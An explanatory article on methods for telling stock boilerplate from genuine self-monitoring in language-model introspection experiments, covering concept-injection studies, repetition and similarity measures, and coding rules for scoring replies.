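# Telling boilerplate from self-monitoring in experiments on language models

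## Boilerplate, self-monitoring and the two ways to confuse them

A large language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. Researchers sometimes ask a model whether it knows an answer, how it wrote a poem, or whether anything odd is happening in its processing. The answers are self-reports, which *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) defines as statements about the model's own nature, inner workings or behaviour. Self-reports are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a model can produce a fluent sentence about its inner workings whether or not anything in those workings prompted it.

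In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models in the prompt that a researcher could plant "thoughts" in their neural networks, then asked whether they detected one. On some trials Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity (concept injection); on control trials Lindsey changed nothing. The models usually answered control trials with a denial such as "I don't detect any injected thought", and none of the publicly released models claimed a detection in 100 such trials. On injected trials, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. With the concept "dust", for instance, its reply began "I notice something unusual". It failed on most injected trials, often giving the same denial as on control trials.

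The same few sentences therefore appear many times in the transcripts of such an experiment. Some may track an event inside the model, while others appear regardless of what happens there. The scorer has to distinguish between them.

### Where the repetition comes from

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text. Because the draw is random, two runs of the same prompt can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, while higher values give unlikely tokens a greater chance.

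When a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, random sampling hardly affects which token it produces. Suppose each of the first six tokens of a reply has a probability of 0.97, given the ones before it. The experimenter then sees the same opener (the first sentence or first few words of a reply) in 0.97⁶, or about 83%, of runs. Open-ended prompts do not prevent this repetition. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 replies compared time to a river. The other 146 used a wide range of less common comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets and weavers.

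Training narrows the range further. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue, which produces a "base model" (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). In post-training, developers adjust it on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant's replies fit what they want. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect in the open model family Olmo 3. They drew 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and estimated how many of the 16 differed in meaning. The figure fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants, while variety of wording held steady or rose. An assistant can therefore say the same thing in many wordings, so a search for exact duplicates will miss much of the repetition.

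Chat models also rely on a chat template, which consists of markers, hidden from the user, that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Without the marker for the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message, according to Hugging Face's software guide *Chat templates*. The template also affects what models write about themselves. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found that eight open models disclaimed inner experience ("I'm just an AI") more often with the template than without it, though their trained parameters were the same in both cases.

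### What makes a sentence boilerplate

Boilerplate is wording that could be swapped between replies of the same kind without loss. This definition follows *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025), which calls responses boilerplate when they are "interchangeable within their class". One of its examples is a reply to a user's thanks, in which the model says that the user is welcome and that it is glad to have assisted with something. Only the thing it assisted with varies.

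One study tested whether a stock reply could be detected before the model wrote it, in order to save computing costs. It used about 3,000 chats of four types: requests that a model would refuse, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. A simple classifier identified the type from the first token's probabilities alone in 97.4% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. This shows that the kind of reply begins to take shape by the first token. It does not show that every reply in a class was stock, because the labels were based on the kind of prompt and not on reading the replies.

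Whether reports are interchangeable depends on which class of reports is considered, and the choice of class can decide whether a report counts as boilerplate. In Lindsey's experiment, swapping any two denials from control trials would lose no information, but swapping a control-trial denial with an "I notice something unusual" from an injected trial would destroy the record of which trials the model picked out.

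The definition also doesn't specify why a stock phrase appeared. Some of Kainan and Zychlinski's ordinary prompts were missing necessary text, such as one that asked for a translation of "the sentence below" but included no sentence. The first-token probabilities for these prompts were close to those for the refusals, because the models were about to explain that they could not help. That explanation is as standard as any other refusal, but a reader can infer from it that something was missing.

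### What counts as self-monitoring

The idea of self-monitoring comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided a thinking system into two levels. The object level does the work, such as learning a list of words, and the meta-level holds a running model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information about the work up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops the work. A student monitors when she judges that she has nearly learnt a word, and exercises control when she studies it for another minute.

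Real monitoring can still be poor. In an earlier experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens treated people's accounts of their own minds as data to explain, much as someone studying optics examines a telescope for its distortions as well as for what it shows.

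Research on language models has borrowed this vocabulary loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of metacognition, the umbrella term for monitoring and control; many papers apply it to any model that revises its own output. Scoring transcripts requires a narrower term, so from here on self-monitoring means tracking one's own processing or performance so that a report or action changes when the thing tracked changes.

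As a working test, a report counts as self-monitoring only if it depends on the state it describes. Lindsey calls this requirement grounding, and Comșa and Shanahan likewise require a causal process that links the internal state to the report. A report can be true and still fail this test. For example, a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is right, but it learned the phrase in training and could repeat it without inspecting its own architecture.

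A single reply can neither pass nor fail this test. The experimenter needs two sets of trials that differ in the state and in nothing the model could read, and then a subtraction:

P(report | state present) − P(report | state absent)

The difference is about zero for a phrase that the model produces regardless of the condition. It was about 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.1 in Lindsey's experiment, which is a strict figure because it counts only replies in which the model also named the right concept.

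The same subtraction works for actions. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly everything, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct. Any one of R1's withdrawals looks like caution, but over hundreds of questions they give almost no information about which answers are wrong.

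The test does not show how information about the state reaches the report, and researchers disagree about which routes count. Comșa and Shanahan accept a report in which a model infers its own temperature setting from the text it has just written. Lindsey rejects a report if the model's earlier output reveals the state. Separate tests are needed to show whether a report draws on privileged access, meaning information that an outside observer could not get from the input or output.

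### The two errors

The first error is to mistake boilerplate for self-monitoring. Suppose a model says "I notice a faint tension in my processing, as if two lines of thought were competing" in 30 of 50 trials in which somebody interfered with it and in 31 of 50 in which nobody did. The reply is boilerplate, even though it sounds like an observation, because it appears about equally often with and without interference. An experimenter who counts the 30 as detections credits the model with an ability that these trials give no evidence of.

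Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and described reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do.

The opposite error is to dismiss a real signal because its wording is standard. Suppose a model gives the identical reply, "Something seems off in my processing", on 38 of 50 trials with interference and on 1 of 50 without. A filter for duplicate text would delete all 39 replies and so remove the best evidence in the experiment. Accurate denials can be dismissed for the same reason. A model that monitored itself perfectly would correctly answer "I don't detect any injected thought" on every control trial.

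*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models, including Qwen3-235B. When Qwen claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. A scorer could err by treating this filler word as self-monitoring, or by discarding the detection claim along with it as boilerplate. Qwen never claimed a detection in 30 trials without an injection. Injection also made it say yes to some absurd questions, so part of the effect is a bias towards "yes", but at some settings it claimed detections clearly more often than that bias would explain.

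### Why wording cannot settle the matter

Reading the sentences more closely would not remove either error. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of which describes what goes on in people's heads. Lindsey remarks that this gives models a playbook for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, distrusts self-reports for the same reason and tests whether models use their own confidence in a game. Models can even write as if they were human. Marks and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 4.5 referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A vivid or original description of an inner state is therefore weak evidence that the state exists. Comșa and Shanahan caution, however, that an ability to imitate introspection does not rule out real introspection.

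Identical reports are also weak evidence of boilerplate. If the model's state is the same on every trial, a true report of it may be the same too, just as a thermometer gives the same reading all day in a room that stays at 20 degrees.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same sentence. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold (activations are the numbers that make up a model's internal activity). Such a rule could report interference reliably and would pass the dependence test. In their view, it still would not monitor the state as such. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states before they call it introspection.

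Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, set a less demanding standard than Singh's. They hold that a model has introspective access if it detects a change made inside it and its report depends on the change, does not pass through the model's own text, and is more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. They also found components inside models that can suppress a report while others still carry information about where the change was, so an answer of "none" does not prove that nothing registered. The dependence test separates reports that track something from phrases that track nothing, but deciding between Singh's standard and Zou's requires looking at the mechanism.

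### Judging parts of a reply

A stock opener can precede a substantive answer. In one of Lindsey's trials, with the concept "amphitheaters" injected, the model began with the usual denial, stumbled over the word in the next sentence, and then reversed its answer. A scorer who reads only the opener would record a denial and miss the reversal. Whether the reversal counts as a detection depends on the scoring rule, and Lindsey's rule excludes it because the model had already written the word.

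When Comșa and Shanahan prompted Gemini to estimate whether its temperature was high or low, the output began with a disclaimer about having no direct access to its parameters, followed by a correct estimate that the temperature was relatively low. Only the estimate is worth testing, since the disclaimer is boilerplate. One correct "low" is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because the same prompt at a high temperature did not produce an accurate answer.

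Successful replies divide in the same way. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept, but could not check its remark that the thought seemed "overly intense", which may be embellishment. Scorers often need to judge a single sentence or clause, and the scoring rule has to specify which one.

Experimenters first measure how interchangeable the replies are and decide which parts answer the question. They then compare the replies with those from trials in which there was nothing to notice, and test for inside information and for a matching change in behaviour. They examine standard denials and the effect of leaving replies out last, because either can overturn a result that the earlier steps seemed to support.

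## Measuring how interchangeable the responses are

Whether a reply is interchangeable depends on the other replies, so the experimenter has to collect a set of them first. Most of the measures come from research on repetitiveness in AI-written emails, poems and stories, and few researchers have tried them on self-reports.

### Collecting the replies

The experimenter sends each prompt many times, each time in a new conversation so that no reply can copy an earlier one. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) collected up to ten replies per prompt from each of 18 models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50, which gives a much steadier estimate. If a model uses one opener half the time, that opener will usually appear in 2 to 8 of ten replies, so it could look rare or nearly universal. In 50 replies, it will usually appear 18 to 32 times.

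The experimenter should also record the temperature and other settings, because they change how much the replies vary. Roongta and colleagues used each provider's default settings and kept no full record of them, so nobody can regenerate their 19,928 texts exactly.

The prompts should include several wordings of the self-report question and some unrelated requests, such as questions about tax. Suppose "That's a fascinating question" opens 80% of a model's replies about its own processing. If it also opens 75% of the replies about tax, the model begins most replies that way. If it opens none of them, the phrase is specific to questions about the model's processing, though the model may still use it regardless of what is happening inside it.

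Next, the experimenter splits each reply into an opener and a remainder, using a rule fixed in advance, and measures the two parts separately. Otherwise, a stock opener followed by a distinctive answer would produce a middling score that describes neither part.

### Counting openers

The simplest measure is the share of replies that begin with the commonest opener. Roongta and colleagues put each reply in lower case, keep its first five words and look for exact matches. If p is the share of the N replies to a prompt that use the commonest opener, p is at least 1/N even when no two replies match. They therefore subtract that floor and rescale:

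score = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

When six of ten replies open identically, the score is 100 × (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 56. With p averaged over 112 writing tasks, the models' scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large.

Exact matching misses paraphrases, so "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openers. It also counts correct repetition, such as a greeting to the recipient named in the prompt, which was the most common opener in 474 of 536 combinations of model and email task. Removing greetings and headings lowered the models' scores by 1.2 to 8.7 points, although Mistral Large still scored 90.0.

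A prompt can also determine how replies begin. For one email task, 78% of replies from the 18 models began with the same five words, compared with a median of 20% across tasks. An experimenter who asks a model to begin by stating whether it detects an injected thought should expect the same effect.

Pooling replies to many different prompts makes the measure stricter, because an opener must then suit many subjects to score highly. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the most common four-word opener began 2.7% to 4.4% of stories from the median model and 22% from the most repetitive one. *Loyal Agents* (2026) checks generated queries for monotony using the share that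 begin with the most common five-word opener, and treats 2.5% to 3.6% as evidence of variety. These shares are only roughly comparable, since a three-word opener recurs more easily than a five-word one.

### Overlapping words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. To compare two replies, the experimenter lists the distinct n-grams in each and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either. This is the Jaccard similarity:

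J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The average over all pairs of replies describes the set.

"I notice something unusual in my processing" and "I notice nothing unusual in my processing" each have seven distinct words and share six, so J = 6/8 = 0.75, although one reports an event and the other denies it. If we compare three-word runs instead, the sentences share two of eight and the similarity falls to 0.25. "A strange thought seems to have appeared" means nearly the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it. Word overlap therefore detects repeated phrasing, but it can be high when meanings differ and low when they match.

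The measure still gives useful comparisons when it has a baseline. Matthews and Hamilton compared poems on the same subject and in the same form by the content words they shared. Haiku overlapped most, at 0.159, and couplets least, at 0.082. For every form and model, the overlap was higher than between poems drawn at random. Without the random pairs for comparison, a similarity of 0.159 would look low.

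Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, measured similarity using four-character runs, because Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words. Two replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.275, against 0.133 for two people answering the same prompt. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, which could have distorted the comparison, but the gap barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.138, when every reply was cut to 500 characters. They averaged over pairs instead of pooling all the text because they had 50 replies from each model but only about three from people, and a larger pool repeats more runs regardless of who wrote it.

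### Compression

A file compressor such as gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. Joining all the replies into one file and compressing it therefore gives a quick measure of repetition:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher ratio means more repetition. Some descriptions turn the fraction upside down, so a published ratio needs its direction stated.

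*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares this ratio with slower measures on news summaries and finds that it captures much the same information as most n-gram scores. It also shows that length strongly affects the ratio. A sample of full news articles, averaging 452 words, had a ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles, because longer texts contain more repeats. The paper concludes that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable, and suggests truncation as a crude remedy.

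A single ratio for the whole file does not identify which replies are alike. One reply that repeats itself can raise the ratio as much as two replies that repeat each other. Gzip also looks back only about 32,000 characters, so in a long file it misses a sentence that recurs hundreds of replies later. Compressing only the openers, which are short and similar in length, avoids much of this trouble.

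### Repeated grammar

Replies can follow the same pattern while using different words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, look for such patterns in parts of speech. Their software labels every word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, finds the 100 most common sequences of labels of a given length, between four and eight, and retrieves the phrases that fit them. A sequence that recurs often enough is a template. One template covers both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a".

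Shaib and colleagues report the template rate, the share of texts with at least one template. Because longer texts are more likely to contain one, the researchers also divide the average number of templates per text by the average number of words. In film-review summaries from the open model OLMo-7B, the rate for six-word templates stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% across the sampling settings they tried. Raising the temperature changed some of the words but not the sentence patterns.

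A rate that close to 100% makes it hard to distinguish one set of replies from another. Grammatical templates also don't capture content. "I detect an injected thought about dust" and "I detect an injected thought about bread" have the same template, but they differ in the one word that shows whether the model named the right concept. For self-reports, templates are most useful for finding the fixed part of a sentence, so that the experimenter can examine the words that vary.

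### Similarity of meaning

To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers or more. Texts on similar subjects usually get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| is the length of the arrow u. Arrows that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and arrows at right angles have a cosine of 0. As with word overlap, the experimenter averages the cosine over all pairs of replies.

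Embedding similarity catches paraphrases that exact matching misses, but its values depend on the embedding model. The human answers that Davey and colleagues collected had an average similarity of 0.657 under one embedding model and 0.727 under another. Incoherent output can also lower the scores. Their smallest models produced meaningless strings of characters in languages such as Japanese and Basque, which made the models look diverse.

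Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two replies express the same idea. When they told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in rose by 66% within the average model. But the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that nobody has validated a measure of similarity in meaning against human judgement at the scale researchers now use it.

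### Similar compared with what?

A dispute about the Artificial Hivemind shows how much a similarity score depends on its baseline. Jiang and colleagues use that name for language models' tendency to repeat their own answers and each other's. They put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25. In 79% of model-question combinations, the average similarity between a model's own replies exceeded 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Randomly paired replies, mostly to different questions, scored 0.1 to 0.2.

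Schaeffer and colleagues object to that last comparison. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about atmospheric oxygen share no subject, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to one question will be more alike than those two texts. As a harder baseline, they propose pairs of replies that answer the same question with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

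They identified pairs of original replies with different ideas in two ways. For 50 questions, an algorithm grouped the replies by their embeddings. For 15 questions, a language model read 100 replies per question and labelled the main idea of each. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and 32% and 20% of them, respectively, exceeded 0.8. A score of 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two replies say the same thing.

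Part of the original finding still holds. Even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that newer models' similarity to themselves averaged 0.805, so they dispute only what the number means. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than as a matched baseline.

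Neither group knew how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Davey and colleagues partly solved this problem with an existing collection of volunteers' answers, which gave them 390 prompts in 13 languages with about three human answers each. They gave the same prompts to 23 open models. All the figures in this table were calculated with the same embedding model, but the prompts differ between studies.

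| Pairs of replies | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Responses from two different models are more similar than responses to unrelated prompts by about 0.64, but more similar than two people's answers to the same prompt by only 0.09. This second gap appeared in 12 of the 13 languages, all but Basque. The human sample is small and the people wrote much shorter answers, but the result points the same way as the part of the original finding that survived. Models do repeat themselves and each other more than people do, but by much less than the unrelated-prompt baseline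 suggested.

The same difficulty affects self-reports. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment on seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The models were told to keep their focus on focus itself, then asked to describe their current state in five adjectives. The average similarity of the answers was 0.657, compared with 0.628 after writing about Roman history, 0.587 after generating ideas about consciousness, and 0.603 with no preliminary task. The paper presents the closer agreement as a possible sign that the models had settled into a shared internal state.

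The same agreement could also be read as a sign of stock wording. The instruction is a simpler explanation than either reading, since telling every model to attend to its focus and its present state would make the adjectives more similar. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the 9,591 pairs in the main condition come from only 139 replies, and pairs that share a reply are not independent. A fairer baseline would be adjectives from models asked to describe someone else concentrating in that way.

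### Mismatching prompts and replies

If a sentence is boilerplate, it should fit a different prompt about as well as its own. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method called Shuffle-Aware Discriminator (SHAD) in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*. They wanted to train models to use software tools without spending effort on the standard phrases in the examples.

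SHAD begins with 1% of the examples and shuffles them, so that each request sits beside the answer to another. A copy of the model then trains on the mismatched pairs. It cannot learn which answer belongs to which request, but it can learn the phrases that occur in most answers. Finally, the method compares how well the original and the retrained model predict each token of a normal answer. The measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next:

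loss difference = loss after shuffled training − loss before

If the difference is zero or negative, the token was at least as predictable after the shuffled training, and SHAD classes it as boilerplate. Otherwise it classes the token as reasoning specific to the request. In an answer about finding smartphones, SHAD classed "I should call" as boilerplate and most of the words about smartphones as reasoning.

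Ye and colleagues could check SHAD's labels only on formatting, such as brackets and field names, where it mislabeled 0.82% of tokens in one dataset and 2.62% in another. They found phrases such as "Based on" too ambiguous for people to label consistently. The method may fail when boilerplate comes in many wordings. It can also misclassify a specific word, as when it labeled a tool's name as boilerplate on its second appearance because the model could copy the name from earlier in the same answer.

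To test only whether openers are interchangeable, an experimenter can skip the retraining and use a judge, meaning a person or a second model that sorts replies by a written rule. The experimenter collects 20 replies to each of five prompts, then shows the judge one opener at a time alongside the five prompts and asks which prompt the reply answered. The experimenter then repeats the test with the rest of each reply. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

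Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge is right for 22 of the 100 openers and 90 of the 100 remainders. Guessing would give between 12 and 28 correct answers at least 19 times in 20, so a score of 22 doesn't suggest that the openers carry information about the prompts. The 90 correct answers on the remainders show that the judge can do the task when the text carries that information. But 100 openers are too few to rule out a weak connection, and the judge's answers need to be checked against those of other readers.

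The experimenter should also remove words copied from the prompt. Otherwise, a judge could match "Hi Carol" to the only prompt that mentions Carol, even though the greeting is standard. If the prompts cover very different subjects, the remaining text is also easy to match, and a high score then shows only that the text responds to the prompt.

That limit matters most when the prompt doesn't contain what the model is supposed to notice. In Lindsey's concept-injection experiment, the model reads the same kind of text whether or not a researcher has altered its internal activity. Shuffling prompts would leave every sentence as plausible as before, so the test would classify even a correct detection as boilerplate. The experimenter has to shuffle the hidden conditions instead. If the researcher injected five different concepts, a judge can read each reply and try to pick the injected concept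 from the list. If the judge does better than chance, the wording varies with the injection.

### Reading the first token

An experimenter with access to a model's token probabilities can look for a stock reply before the model writes any of it. Kainan and Zychlinski did this with their four types of chat. Their program assigned each chat the most common type among the three other chats with the most similar first-token probabilities. On chats held back from the comparison set, it was right at least 97.4% of the time.

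These types were easy to separate because thanks and greetings almost determine the reply, and the requests labelled as refusals came from a collection of harmful prompts while the ordinary chats came from general instructions. The program may have partly recognised the kind of request. Several models achieved perfect scores on greetings, but greetings made up only about 1.4% of the data, or some 40 chats.

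A small test suggests that the first-token probabilities reflect the reply that follows. Kainan and Zychlinski made the same request for a Black Forest cake recipe twice, once with an instruction saying that the assistant could not provide it. The instruction moved the probabilities towards those for refusals.

The requests with missing text landed near the refusals, which shows a limit of the method. It may group a model's refusal to build a weapon with its failure to find the paragraph it should summarise. An experimenter studying self-monitoring would want to separate those cases.

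Kainan and Zychlinski did not test self-reports, so their accuracy figures don't show how well their method would separate a recited denial from one that depends on the model's state. The probabilities could still help with this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the usual first token of a denial falls from 0.99 on control trials to 0.97 on injected ones. An experimenter would probably miss the difference in fifty sampled replies of each kind, but could read it directly from the probabilities. The full list of probabilities is available for open models, but Kainan and Zychlinski could obtain only the top 20 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

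### Candidates for discounting

Phrases that score high on these measures may deserve no weight as evidence, but someone still has to check them. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, people reviewed the 80 most repeated sentence openers in English and Spanish stories and confirmed 94% as stock machine phrasing. The rest were genre conventions, such as "once upon a time".

A common opener can also affect the text that follows it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that "Okay" is the first word of 82.5% of 148,607 written-out chains of reasoning. Any measure of repetition would class it as boilerplate, but the paper treats such words as cues that lead a model into reasoning. A version of Olmo 3 with only its initial training continued "Okay" with "so I'm not sure", but continued "Chicken" with text about a rabbit and a farmer. A cue's frequency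 is also a poor guide to its effect. "Hmm" opened only 13 of the chains, yet the model was about as accurate with it as with "Okay", scoring between 30% and 32%.

Standard denials of experience are obvious candidates for interchangeable responses. The models in the five-adjective experiment were also asked directly about subjective experience. In the control conditions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o gave versions of "As a language model, I do not have direct subjective experience". An experimenter can reasonably mark these sentences as interchangeable and, for now, not count them as self-observation. They should stay in the data, though, because repetition alone does not show that a reply is empty.

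## Deciding what counts as an answer to the task

Measures of repetition show which phrases to distrust, but an experimenter still has to decide what each reply says. For example, the reply "Great question! I don't detect anything" contains both a stock phrase and an answer. A coding rule is a written instruction for how a judge should categorise such a reply.

### Writing the rule first

The experimenter can draft the rule using a small batch of practice replies, then apply it unchanged to new ones. Anyone who settles the rule after seeing the results may choose, even unintentionally, the version that gives the result they hoped for. The rule should list the categories, give examples of borderline cases, and specify which replies count towards the total.

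One useful criterion is that the reply names a detail specific to its trial. If the experimenter injects "bread" on one trial and "volcanoes" on the next, a standard phrase will not name the right word each time. Another is that the reply makes a claim that could be wrong. "I detect an injected thought" is false on a control trial, but "my processing is complex and hard to describe" would be equally safe on any trial. The reply should also still answer the question after the judge removes its opening phrase.

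A correct denial on a control trial cannot meet the first criterion, because it names no detail. The other two criteria are therefore better for deciding whether a reply is an answer, and the first for deciding how much we can learn from a positive answer.

The judge also needs a list of openers to remove. "That's a fascinating question" belongs on the list if the model also opens replies on unrelated topics, such as tax, that way. "I notice something unusual" may be just as common in the experiment, but removing it would remove the model's claim to have noticed something.

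Finally, the rule should specify how much of the reply to read. In Lederman and Mahowald's concept-injection experiments, Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply on average. Correct names appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on where in the model the concept was injected. A judge who stopped after the first sentence would therefore record most of the wrong guesses but miss many of the correct names.

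### Sorting replies in three steps

Lederman and Mahowald had a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, sort every reply in three steps:

1. **Coherence.** The reply is coherent, denies introspection, is garbled, is off topic, or hallucinates (mentions things that are not in the question).
2. **Detection.** A coherent reply says yes, no or something unclear about whether the model detected an injected thought.
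3. **Identification.** A "yes" reply names the correct concept, names a wrong one, or is vague because it names none.

The category for denying introspection covers replies such as "I don't have thoughts, so I can't detect one", which is a claim about the model in general that it could make on any trial. It excludes the similar reply "No injected thought detected", which is about the current trial and which the judge's instructions list as coherent.

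Lederman and Mahowald calculate detection rates from the coherent replies and the denials of introspection together. They leave out garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies as uninformative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 injected trials produce 60 coherent replies, 10 denials of introspection and 30 garbled replies, and that 18 of the coherent replies claim a detection. The same 18 claims can then give three different rates:

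| Replies in the denominator | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 18% |
| Coherent replies and denials of introspection (70) | 26% |
| Coherent replies only (60) | 30% |

The choice matters most when the injection is strong, because strong injections garble more replies. Lederman and Mahowald reported only injection strengths at which at least 5% of replies stayed usable in every layer (successive stage of the model's computation) they tested. A detection rate could therefore be based on as few as 5% of replies. Readers need to know how many replies were excluded from both control and injected trials, as well as the rate.

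The third step was lenient. The judge was instructed to accept any answer close in meaning to the concept, such as "cold" for "snow" or "hamburger" for "food". Lederman and Mahowald decided that the judge was sometimes too permissive, so for a later experiment they searched the replies for the concept word itself. A word search gives the same result every time, but it also counts replies that mention snow without any claim that the model detected it.

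### Requiring the right concept

Lindsey set a stricter standard for success. The model had to reply coherently, say that it noticed an injected thought, and correctly name the concept either in that statement or after it. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies.

The requirement about order rules out replies like the "amphitheaters" reversal. Lederman and Mahowald are more lenient. Under their instructions, "algorithms...wait, I think that's the injected thought!" counts as a correct detection, with a note that the concept came first.

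The two rules also differ on denials of introspection, which Lindsey's instructions class as incoherent and Lederman and Mahowald put in their own category. Neither rule counts them as detections. Lindsey reports successes as a share of trials, so a garbled reply lowers the success rate, whereas Lederman and Mahowald would exclude such a reply.

Lindsey's rule is stricter about some replies but not others. It accepts "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept, although that sentence doesn't mention an injected thought. It also accepts a hesitant "I think I detect an injected thought about" the concept, whereas Lederman and Mahowald's instructions have a separate category for uncertainty. The rule should include examples like these because two careful judges could easily disagree about them.

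Lindsey counts any claim of detection on a control trial as a false alarm, whether or not the model names a concept. A hit also requires naming the concept, which makes it harder for a model to score well by guessing. However, a model that notices a disturbance but can't name it gets no credit. Lederman and Mahowald's separate code for "yes" measures more directly whether the model notices anything.

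Even a plain "yes" can express more than one claim. A report of "an unusual or injected thought" counts under Lindsey's instructions for judging the answer. Singh and colleagues object that "my current state is unusual" and "my activations were intervened on" are different claims, although both are true on the same trials in an experiment with only normal and injected trials. Coding the two claims separately would let the experimenter compare them later, on trials where only one is true.

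### Coding four replies

Suppose an experimenter injects "bread" into a model and asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The table shows how to code four invented replies.

| Reply | Answers the question without its opener? | Lederman and Mahowald | Success for Lindsey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a fascinating question about my own processing." | No | Off topic | No |
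| "That's a fascinating question about my own processing. I detect an injected thought about bread." | Yes | Coherent, yes, correct | Yes |
| "I detect an injected thought about bread." | Yes | Coherent, yes, correct | Yes |
| "I detect an injected thought, but I can't tell what it is about." | Yes | Coherent, yes, vague | No |

The second and third replies differ only in the opener, so they should get the same codes, and they do. If the third reply named "apple" instead, Lederman and Mahowald would still count it as a detection with a wrong identification, but it would fail Lindsey's rule.

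The vague reply makes a claim, since it would be false on a control trial. But it contains no detail from this trial, so a model could produce it by guessing "yes".

Lederman and Mahowald's method excludes the first reply as off topic, which gives a detection rate of three out of three and a correct-identification rate of two out of three. Lindsey's method gives a success rate of two out of four. An experimenter could truthfully report 100%, 67% or 50% from the same four replies, so experimenters have to choose the rule and the denominator before collecting the data.

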